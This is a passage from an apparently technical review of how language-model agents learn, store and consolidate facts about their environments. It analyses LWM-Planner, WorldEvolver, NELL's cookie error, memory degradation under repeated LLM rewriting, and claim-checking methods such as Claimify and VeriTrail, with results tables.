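An error of 0.01 is also too optimistic for an agent with a false fact. The survey's lemma defines the model error as the largest error in any situation. "(1,2) is a hole" makes the simulator completely wrong about what happens when the agent enters that square, so the model error is large however good the other predictions are. The survey also gives a second version, which uses the average error over the data an agent has collected, plus a term for how much the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. The false hole would add nothing to that average, since the agent never steps there. The risk would appear only in the second term, for a plan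 that crosses the square.

Holt and colleagues used their formula to motivate the design but did not measure any of its terms. They also specified, but did not run, an experiment that would have shown how much the simulator's errors hurt performance by replacing the simulator with the game's own rules and keeping everything else the same.

### LWM-Planner's results

The main comparison does show that facts can be very useful. These are the average total rewards over 300 moves, with GPT-4o as the language model:

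| Agent | Frozen Lake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld A | ALFWorld B | ALFWorld C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner | 31.80 | 150.30 | 21.33 | 22.89 | 19.50 |
| Facts without lookahead | 20.20 | 149.70 | 4.70 | 15.50 | 10.60 |
| ReAct | −265.20 | 92.00 | 12.60 | 12.80 | 12.50 |
| Reflexion | −61.10 | 87.20 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.33 |
| Random moves | −80.00 | −289.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CrafterMini is a small text game in which the agent gathers materials to make an iron pickaxe. The agent in the second row is ReAct with LWM-Planner's fact list but no search. On Frozen Lake, plain ReAct fell into a hole on nearly nine moves out of ten, far more often than an agent moving at random. Adding the facts alone made its score positive.

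In ALFWorld A, the agent with facts but no lookahead did worse than ReAct without facts, averaging 4.70 successes (95% confidence interval ±2.46) against 12.60 (±0.37). When the agent with facts succeeded, it needed about 15 moves, compared with ReAct's 25. At that rate, its successes account for only about 70 of its 300 moves, and it spent the rest on failed attempts. A misleading fact that kept the agent away from the right cupboard could produce this pattern, but so could other faults. The published case study gives the facts only for Frozen Lake, so outsiders cannot check whether a misleading fact was the cause.

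The result also was not repeated elsewhere in the same paper. In a separate single run of the same task, the agent with facts scored 20 and ReAct scored 5. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the agent with facts scored 11.4 and ReAct scored 3.4.

Holt and colleagues also ran the full set of 134 ALFWorld tasks and counted how many each agent solved at least once:

| Agent | Tasks solved at least once | Average total reward per task |
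|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner | 91.8% | 10.42 |
| Facts without lookahead | 98.5% | 8.53 |
| ReAct | 100.0% | 5.00 |
| Reflexion | 92.5% | 4.36 |

LWM-Planner succeeded about twice as often as ReAct overall, but it never solved 11 of the tasks. According to the paper's task-by-task scores, ReAct solved each of those 11 four or five times. The agent with facts but no lookahead also solved all of them, one of them 28 times. LWM-Planner's failures might come from errors in the simulation or the value estimates, or from a bad entry on its list of facts, since each agent collects its own.

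The number of runs is unclear. The method description gives three random seeds (runs with different random starting points), while the main table's caption gives ten. For the 134 tasks, one table reports the average reward as the result of single runs, and another reports the same number as the average of three. The success rate of 91.8% corresponds to 123 of the 134 tasks, which matches the single-run scores.

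### Whether the experiments tested the facts

Holt and colleagues' ablation table has no version without facts, although they write that their ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system, point to the facts as the main source of the gains. The table varies only the search depth and the number of actions per square, and its results are very noisy. On one ALFWorld task the default planner scored 21 with a 95% interval of ±229, and on another a search depth of one scored 27 while the default depth of three scored 15.

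Better evidence comes from a comparison on Frozen Lake that includes Tree of Thoughts, which searches ahead without learned facts. On this board, searching further did not make up for not knowing where the holes were. Tree of Thoughts scored between −51 and −62 at every depth from one to five, about the same as ReAct's −50. The agent with facts but no search scored 2, and LWM-Planner with a two-step search scored 8. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gap is large.

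That comparison shows the value of facts that are mostly right. The case study lists 16 facts after Episode 7, and all of them fit the board. Only "(0,0) is ice" is questionable, because the game describes that square as the start, but the difference is harmless. None of the experiments added a false fact to the list and measured how much reward the agent lost as a result.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

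LWM-Planner simulates before every move and follows the scores. Other designs let the agent decide whether to ask for a prediction and what to do with it, so it has a chance to ignore a bad one. But *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom call a world model even when it would help, and that larger or more capable models call one even less often. When agents did call one, they often simulated only one possible future or overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning.

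WorldEvolver, a system from June 2026, filters the predictions an agent sees. After the agent drafts an action, a separate world model predicts what the agent would observe next. If the world model's confidence is too low, WorldEvolver withholds the prediction. Otherwise, the agent sees it and can revise the draft.

The world model has two stores. One contains real transitions, each recording a situation, an action and the result. The other contains general rules, which a language model writes when a prediction is wrong. One such rule is that examining an object does not move it. With Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, the two stores raised the share of exactly correct predictions on ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%. The transitions alone raised it to 47.2%, and the rules alone to 7.5%. The rules helped more on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, where adding them to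 the transitions raised the share from 34.7% to 51.6%.

The gains in completed tasks were much smaller. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of five attempts. ReflAct is a version of ReAct in which the agent considers its progress towards the goal before each action.

| Model | Environment | Agent | No world model | Every prediction shown | Low-confidence predictions withheld |
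|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld | ReAct | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld | ReflAct | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld | ReAct | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld | ReflAct | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ALFWorld | ReAct | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ALFWorld | ReflAct | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ScienceWorld | ReAct | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
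| GPT-5.4-mini | ScienceWorld | ReflAct | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

In four of the eight settings, the agent did worse when shown every prediction than with no world model. A competing method that predicts several steps ahead did more harm, cutting GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld with ReflAct from 50.0% to 30.6%. In every setting, withholding doubtful predictions worked better than showing them all, and in six it also worked better than having no world model. These differences are mostly small, and the confidence intervals overlap with those for no world model in all eight settings. The filter helped the weaker model more reliably. WorldEvolver's developers suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could already work out many consequences by itself.

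In another experiment, much worse predictions barely affected success. Clearing the world model's memory before each trajectory cut exact predictions on ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, while clearing it before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because in the second the agent kept its memory across all five attempts at a task. But a wrong prediction also can't cause a failure unless it changes what the agent does, and even then the agent may recover. Gemma changed its draft action on only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction. LWM-Planner has no draft action, so it depends more directly on its simulator.

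WorldEvolver measures confidence by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to each word or part of a word in its prediction. The model is overconfident. On ALFWorld, its average confidence was 0.99, but its predictions scored only 0.76 on a measure of word overlap with what actually happened. WorldEvolver therefore uses confidence only to rank predictions, with thresholds around 0.99999. The ranking is also rough, since the more confident of two predictions of different quality was better only 66% of the time on ALFWorld and 70% on ScienceWorld, compared with 50% by chance.

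Accurate memories can mislead the world model too. In one ALFWorld task, the agent considered taking a soap bottle from a garbage can. The world model retrieved an accurate memory of taking another soap bottle from a shelf and predicted that the agent would pick this one up, but the action had no effect.

A confidence threshold would probably not catch the false hole at (1,2) either. The model's confidence reflects how well a prediction fits its prompt, which includes the false entry "(1,2) is a hole", so it would likely predict a fall there with near certainty.

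## How errors build up as facts are rewritten and reused

Shortening a list of facts can introduce errors even when every fact was extracted correctly. After Episode 7, LWM-Planner's list had three true entries saying that (3,0), (3,1) and (3,2), in the bottom row of the frozen lake, are holes. A language model asked to shorten the list might replace them with "row 3 is all holes", which is false because the goal is at (3,3). Holt and colleagues report no such mistake, but if it happened, the next compression would start from the false line, without the three true entries to correct it.

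Errors accumulate when later steps of a system build on the output of earlier steps, so that mistakes grow in number or seriousness. A single bad extraction leaves one false entry, and errors accumulate only if the system reuses its output in a loop. One such loop forms when a model repeatedly consolidates its own entries. Another forms when stored entries influence what the agent does and the agent then learns from the record of its actions.

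Even a small error rate matters when an agent repeatedly rewrites the same entry. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the entry, it would have only a 15% chance of surviving 190 rewrites.

A neural network that trains on a new task can lose its skill at an old one, because the training changes weights that the old task depends on. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, differs from the buildup of errors in a fact store, because an agent with a fact store changes only text and keeps its weights fixed.

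### NELL and the baked goods

A well-documented early case, from before language-model agents, is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started this program in January 2010 to read the web around the clock and collect facts. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first version, which started with 123 categories and 55 relations, and 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL used the facts it had to learn new text patterns, then used those patterns to find more facts. It accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. It never removed a fact it had accepted.

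In 67 days, NELL accepted 242,453 facts. Human judges checked 100 facts each from the beginning, middle and end of the run, and found 90%, 71% and 57% correct. Carlson and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the easy facts running out and partly to mistakes that led NELL to make more mistakes.

One of these chains began with the true belief that cookies are baked goods. Because web pages also discuss browser cookies, NELL learned the pattern "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. It then used the pattern to find "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites leave on a computer. A match with one pattern gave a candidate a probability of only 0.5, too low for NELL to accept it without other support. But a separate component, which judged phrases by their wording, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the candidate. The design relied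 on components making mostly independent errors, but both of these errors came from the belief that cookies are baked goods.

NELL, a machine learning system at Carnegie Mellon, classed internet cookies as baked goods, and this error led to others. Because people delete both cookies and files, NELL classed files as baked goods too, according to a New York Times report relayed by the blog post Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010). Tom Mitchell, who led the project, said the cookie error "started this whole avalanche of mistakes", as quoted in Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010). He corrected the cookie entry by hand and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods. After that, the team spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct, according to *NELL*, Carnegie Mellon's profile of the project.

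In the years after this decline, NELL's most confident predictions became more accurate. Later versions of the program could delete beliefs, and people flagged more than 85,000 wrong ones.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

The most thorough study of how errors build up in language-model agents is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, AppWorld (a set of simulated apps) and ARC-AGI Stream (a puzzle test they created). The agents mostly stored advice on how to solve a type of task, with a note on when to use the advice. These entries are longer and more general than "(0,2) is a hole", so the error rates may not apply to a list like LWM-Planner's.

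Each puzzle in ARC-AGI Stream shows examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring. Because the researchers know the rule behind each puzzle, they can recognise a stored strategy that doesn't match any of the puzzles.

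In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model each puzzle with its correct solution and had it update its stored strategies, so the input contained no failed attempts for it to misread. When the model consolidated all 19 solutions in one go, it could still solve the puzzles afterwards. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the success rate.)

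In one example from Zhang and colleagues, after 190 updates on a pool of 19 puzzles, the memory contained a single strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. They gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle in which the right answer was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, the model wrote a short program that passed all ten tests, but with it, the model looked for a frame, followed the stored strategy and passed none.

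The fall from 100% to 53% probably overstates the damage, because a set of puzzles that a model has just solved will include some it solved by luck. In ten repeats of the experiment, the average was 70.0% after consolidating in one go and 55.8% after updating puzzle by puzzle. This 14.2-point difference is still clear, but it is less than a third of the original 47-point fall.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without memory:

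| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The top row has an advantage because the puzzles were chosen for being solvable without memory. The other two rows don't have this problem, and accuracy fell by about 17 points between them. The average also hides that the memory from the first pass helped with some puzzles but kept the model from solving others. The model never solved 11 of the puzzles again, but it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

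### Which part of an update does the damage

Frequent updates also hurt performance on the other benchmarks. On ALFWorld, agents that consolidated trajectories in small batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that consolidated the same trajectories all at once. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined. On WebShop, an agent using a method called Agent Workflow Memory succeeded 64% of the time with a memory built from 8 examples, but only 20% of the time with one built from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

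Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why this isn't catastrophic forgetting. The decline occurs even when the tasks stay the same. Mixing different tasks in a batch makes the decline worse, though it normally reduces catastrophic forgetting. The stores also fill up with statements that were never true, instead of just losing old ones.

To find the cause, they ran ARC-AGI Stream with different limits on what GPT-5.4 could do in each update. These are the scores on new puzzles after 400 updates:

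| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| No consolidation; all correct solutions kept | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, the model scored 38.6%.

Reading old mistakes while writing new entries seems to do about as much harm as rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues single out as the most damaging part. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 21 points. Among the versions that could only add entries, hiding the earlier ones raised it by 20 points. Each of the three restricted versions appears to have been run only once, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The benefit of hiding old entries also disappeared when the model received eight puzzles at a time, perhaps because it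 then made far fewer updates. Hiding them also makes the store grow quickly, because the model can't avoid repeating entries it can't see.

Even the best version that used consolidation did worse than keeping the solutions, which suggests that the model loses some information the first time it summarises.

### Newer models that manage their own memory

A more capable model might be expected to look after its notes better. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models a coding agent called OpenCode and let them inspect, revise and delete their stored notes as they saw fit. They tested each model on 50 puzzles:

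| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates at best score | Score after 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models' scores fell from their peaks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up scoring lower than they did with no memory, GLM 5.2 ended at its starting score, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

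Some decline from the peak is expected by chance, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell 22 points (11 puzzles), which is harder to explain by chance.

Better instructions recovered some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues automatically searched for a prompt that would help GPT-5.4 use a memory degraded by ten passes, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat a stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This works for puzzles because the model is given the examples, but an agent on the frozen lake has no examples to check against for a square it has never visited.

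### How a rewrite goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three faults in the rewritten entries.

One error is wrong grouping, in which the model combines experiences that don't belong together. One strategy for the "inside a frame" puzzles included an instruction to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour. That instruction mixed parts of two other puzzle types and was right for none of the three. The model could tell the types apart when it had time. When it could choose what to keep, it stored examples of all six types, but only after 568 puzzles. When it had to consolidate every eight puzzles, it often merged different types.

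A rule becomes more general with each rewrite until it no longer specifies when it applies. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while working on a single task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version used the term "max size", while the last used "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could refer to almost any numeric property. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept adding to one memory scored 203 fewer points in total than an agent that started a new memory for each task. A language model that graded the entries found about five times as many over-general ones in the single shared memory as in the separate memories.

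If the model sees only one kind of puzzle for a long time, its entries overfit to those particular puzzles. It can still solve exact repeats but fails on simple variations.

The second and third faults are opposites, so an instruction to write more general or more specific entries would not fix both. A household agent might take the same few episodes and record either "kitchen items are in cupboards", which is too vague to help, or "the mug is in cupboard 1", which is too specific.

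### Keeping the episodes

The alternative is to keep the episodes themselves and let the model read them when needed. On ARC-AGI Stream, storing the correct solutions gave the 76.6% in the table above, and accuracy did not decline as more solutions were added. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with the trajectory logs, compared with 57% to 75% for three methods that consolidate. Each log was a summary of an episode rather than a raw record, but the model never merged or rewrote the logs later.

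The advantage of logs was smaller on AppWorld and sometimes reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% there without memory, at most 70% with logs, and 74% with a consolidating method called ACE, so neither kind of memory made much difference.

Zhang and colleagues also let models choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate each episode. The models mostly kept episodes, and in the main experiments they generally did better than models that had to consolidate every time. In the appendix's ten-run averages after 400 puzzles, however, the models with a choice did better when puzzles arrived one at a time (49.0% against 43.2%) but worse when they arrived in batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

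The drawback is that the record never stops growing. In one of the paper's tests, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. Modern models can handle prompts of that length, and adding up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. But having a model read that much text costs money. LWM-Planner can make 169 calls before a single move, so including a 250,000-token history in each would add up to about 42 million tokens per move. Its list of 200 short facts is much shorter than such a history.

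Keeping only a sample of the episodes is a possible compromise. GPT-5.4-mini scored 89% with 64 of the ALFWorld logs, nearly as high as with all of them, and 77% with 16. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction, and recommend abstracting selectively while keeping the original episodes.

### When the episodes contain mistakes

Most of these results come from correct solutions or successful trajectories. A working agent also records its failures and may not identify them as failures. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 received its failed programs alongside its successful ones, which should have helped it remove bad strategies, but two of its five final strategies described a nonexistent rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. The researchers traced this rule to a line of code that kept appearing in the failed programs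 and erased one cell from a row, a bug that the model had treated as a feature of the puzzles.

Agents also copy mistakes directly from stored episodes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, whether or not it was right. They tested three agents that used GPT-4o-mini to query hospital records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and followed one of four policies for storing new ones:

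| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything performed worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. To check that bad examples were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. For the agent that stored everything, the gap between performance with stored paths and with correct paths widened as the run went on, which is consistent with the agent copying errors and then storing the copies.

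The best policy depends on knowing the correct answer, which an agent in use seldom knows. Deleting entries that had led to poor results had the same weakness. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the researchers judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

An error can also move from rules to episodes and back. An agent follows a bad rule, the trajectory records the resulting actions, and the model later extracts the same bad rule from that trajectory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent retrieves a few relevant trajectories, writes temporary guidance if past results suggest it will help, and then discards the guidance. This limits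 how much the model reads, although the archive still grows.

Across three benchmarks and three models, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% success. Storing only trajectories gave 53.5%, storing only rules and summaries gave 49.0%, and storing both gave 49.3%. Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with keeping it for later tasks:

| Model | Benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
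|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four cases, and it helped the weaker model by far the most. The comparison doesn't establish that earlier errors were causing new ones, because kept guidance can also do harm when it is reused on the wrong task. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence, a statistical association between earlier rules and later ones, but they don't present it as proof of cause.

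Their design doesn't completely stop errors from feeding back either, because bad temporary guidance can still shape a trajectory that stays in the archive. Similarly, when an agent finds and deletes a false rule, the episodes in which it followed the rule remain, and a later extraction can produce the rule again.

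## Testing a fact against recorded experience

A false fact is easiest to catch before it enters the store, while the system still has the trajectory that produced it. The system can run two kinds of check at that point. A support test passes the fact if the text of the record shows that it is true. A prediction test gives the fact to the world model, has the model predict the recorded steps again, and passes the fact if the predictions improve.

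The tests can give conflicting results. In Episode 2 on the frozen lake, the agent moved right twice from the start and fell into the hole at (0,2). The table shows how four made-up candidates would do on that short record, assuming the world model predicts that unknown squares are safe.

| Candidate fact | Does the record support it? | Does it improve the predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| "(0,2) is a hole" | Yes | Yes |
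| "(0,2) and (1,2) are holes" | No | Yes |
| "The agent began at (0,0)" | Yes | No |
| "(0,2) is the goal" | No | No |

The claim about two holes correctly predicts the fall, but it includes the false hole at (1,2), which would keep the agent from reaching the goal. A support test would reject the claim because the agent had not visited that square. The statement about where the agent began is true but useless to the planner, which already has the start position in the rules. A prediction test would remove that statement.

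### Checking a fact against its source text

Most work on support tests comes from fact-checking prose. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) call the property that such a test looks for entailment, meaning that if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true.

Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to process a text sentence by sentence. It first removes content that nobody could verify, then tries to resolve any ambiguity from the context, and finally splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. For example, a household log might contain "The box is next to the safe. It is locked." An extractor with this rule would store nothing about a lock,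 so the agent would lose a fact but avoid storing a possibly false one.

When Claimify adds something that the sentence only implies, it puts the addition in brackets. LWM-Planner's list doesn't mark its guesses.

To check entailment, Metropolitansky and Larson gave GPT-4o each claim with its source sentence and context, and asked whether the claim followed. Its answers differed from their own labels on five of 80 claims, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another disagreed with their labels on 32 of the 80 claims in one configuration and 12 in the other.

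A claim can look well supported and still mislead because it omits a condition. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Smith might oppose regulation of health care. To test whether missing context matters, they write the fullest version of the claim, look up evidence for the short and full versions separately, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the short version left out something important.

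The same comparison could show that a fact an agent has learned is too general. The two versions might be "the oven burns bread" and "the oven burns bread on its highest setting", and the agent's other episodes would be the evidence. An episode in which bread baked well on a low setting would count against only the first version.

The checker also has to test the fact exactly as the system stored it. A language model that restates a claim may correct it without flagging the change. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the model to copy each claim word for word, even if it seems implausible or contradictory. Otherwise a checker might turn "(0,2) is ice" into "(0,2) is a hole", approve the corrected version, and leave the false one in the store.

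A support test does not check whether the source is reliable. How much authority a source needs is a separate question, and it matters most when a mistake would be dangerous.

### Tracing an error to the step that introduced it

A fact is harder to check once a system has rewritten it several times. The planner may read a summary of summaries, several steps removed from the original log. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks a claim by working backwards through every text between the claim and its source.

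VeriTrail represents the whole process as a graph, in which each piece of text links to the texts that the model used to write it. For each claim in the final output, it does the following:

1. A language model reads the texts directly behind the output and selects the sentences that bear on the claim. It returns their ID numbers and a summary. VeriTrail discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the selected sentences are always real.
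2. The model decides whether this evidence supports every part of the claim. It can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive.
3. VeriTrail moves one step back. If the claim had support, it follows only the texts that supplied the evidence. If not, it checks everything behind the texts it has just read, in case the model overlooked something.
4. It stops when it reaches the original documents or after a set number of failed checks in a row.

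The earliest record that supports a mistaken claim is where the error came in. If a chapter summary supports the claim but the chapter itself doesn't, the model made the mistake when it summarised the chapter.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. People had judged which claims the sources supported. The table shows, in per cent, how well each method found the unsupported claims. VeriTrail and the passage-retrieval method used GPT-4o.

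| Method | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: rejections that were correct | News: unsupported claims caught | News: rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failed check | 86.5 | 44.1 | 89.8 | 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 70.8 | 75.6 | 55.9 | 84.5 |
| Retrieving the most similar passages | 69.8 | 39.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the whole source | 31.2 | 33.7 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
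| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading all that fits | 17.7 | 68.0 | 29.1 | 60.7 |

VeriTrail did better overall than giving a model the whole source, at least with these older models. Stopping after fewer failed checks let fewer unsupported claims through but rejected more supported ones. About 14% of the book claims were unsupported before checking. When VeriTrail stopped after one failed check, 2.5% of the claims that passed were unsupported, and it rejected 17% of the supported claims. When it allowed three failed checks, 4.6% of the claims that passed were unsupported, and it rejected less than 4% of the supported claims.

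Most of the errors entered after the first summary. For the books, VeriTrail traced 20% of the unsupported claims it caught to summaries of individual passages, 47% to summaries of those summaries, and 32% to the final text. For the news articles, the largest share, 41%, came from reports that summarised groups of related people, places and events. These shares are rough because they average over several versions of VeriTrail, each of which caught only about 24 unsupported claims for the books and 32 for the news. They fit the finding that repeated consolidation damages an agent's memory, and they suggest that checking only the first extraction would miss many errors.

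The checker also makes mistakes, and Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 of them for each set of sources. In one, the model accepted a claim that a character was eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed that she was eager to see Harry, and the model inferred that they were married. In another, the evidence showed that NATO's member states had sent weapons to Ukraine, and the model accepted a claim that NATO itself had also done so, even though it had identified the gap. The model also used outside knowledge, accepting that two companies were "tech giants" when the articles never described them that way. A checker that does this might accept "cupboard 2 holds plates" because kitchen cupboards often do.

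Cost depends mainly on the model. With GPT-4o, VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim, not far below the $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotators. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.09 to $0.14. Much of the cost comes from the length of the sources. A frozen-lake episode has at most 24 moves, so a model could read the whole log at once. But Metropolitansky and Larson tested both tools on prose, whereas an agent's log often shows only that one event followed another, and the agent needs to learn the rule connecting them.

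### LWM-Planner's two filters

LWM-Planner filters facts with a prediction test. Holt and colleagues describe two versions of this test, but their only direct evaluation of the idea used the version that the agent did not run.

| | Filter in the agent | Stronger version, in an appendix |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Error in the predicted reward, ending "and/or" next observation | A weighted sum of all three errors |
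| What it compares predictions with | Unclear; the paper calls it "model-internal rather than ground truth" | The recorded outcomes |
| If the error falls | Accept | Accept |
| If the error stays the same | Reject | Accept if the fact is new |
| Direct test | None | Four planted facts, one trajectory |

In both versions, the language model predicts each recorded step of the finished episode twice, once without the candidate fact and once with it. Testing five candidates on a 24-move episode takes at most 144 predictions, fewer than the 169 calls that LWM-Planner can make before one real move.

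Holt and colleagues call the error "held-out", a term that usually refers to data not used to produce the hypothesis. But here the extractor has just read the same episode. Holt and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere, calling the filter a check in hindsight and "not a causal test".

It is also unclear when the filter was running. The paper's main text includes it, but the pseudocode for updating the list and the notes for rebuilding the agent omit it. The sample configuration contains the weights and threshold of the stronger version. No experiment compares LWM-Planner with and without a filter.

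For the stronger version, the loss at step t is

ℓₜ = αᵣ |r̂ₜ − rₜ| + α_d · 1[d̂ₜ₊₁ ≠ dₜ₊₁] + αₒ · dist(ôₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁)

A hat marks a predicted value, and the same symbol without a hat is the recorded value. The first term is the error in the reward r. The second is 1 if the model is wrong about whether the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. The third is the share of words or symbols one would have to change, add or remove to turn the predicted observation into the real one. The three weights α are all 1 by default.

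The loss for the episode, L, is the average over its steps. The gain from a fact f is

ΔL(f) = L(without f) − L(with f)

The filter accepts the fact if the gain is at least η, a threshold that is 0 by default. But if the gain is exactly 0, it accepts the fact only if no existing fact covers it.

### The step into the hole

To test this version, Holt and colleagues took a trajectory that ended in a hole and added candidate facts about it. They report each decision and describe the errors in words, such as "high" or "very high". They don't publish the losses, but the formula is simple enough to calculate them by hand.

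At the last step of Episode 2, the agent moved right from (0,1), received −1, and the episode ended. According to the paper's table, the model without facts assumes that (0,2) is safe, so it should predict a reward of 0 and no ending. Leaving aside the wording of the observation, the losses for this step are:

| Fact given to the model | Predicted reward | Predicted ending | Reward error | Ending error | Total | Decision in the paper |
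|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| "(0,2) is a hole" | −1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| "(0,2) is a goal" | +1 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | Reject |
| "(0,2) is safe" | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject |
| "The sky is blue" | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject |

The true fact scores much better than having no fact, and all three rejected facts score the same as having no fact. The false "goal" predicts the reward less accurately than having no fact does, but it correctly predicts that the episode ends, so its total score is the same. The false "safe" only repeats what the model already assumed.

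The observation term probably wouldn't break these ties. The recorded observation is "You are at (0,2) on hole". If the model keeps to the game's format, a wrong prediction ends in "ice" or "goal" instead, so one word in six is wrong. That adds about 0.17 to the loss in each case, and the tie remains. The term would separate the candidates only if the model worded its predictions differently, which is unrelated to whether a fact is true.

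The tie rule therefore determines the outcome, but as written it doesn't match the paper's results. "The sky is blue" leaves the predictions unchanged and no existing fact covers it, so the filter should accept it, but the table lists it as rejected. The same mismatch occurs for "goal" and "safe" if their losses tie. The table also gives the error for "safe" as "very high" and the error without facts as "high", although the model treats the square as safe in both cases.

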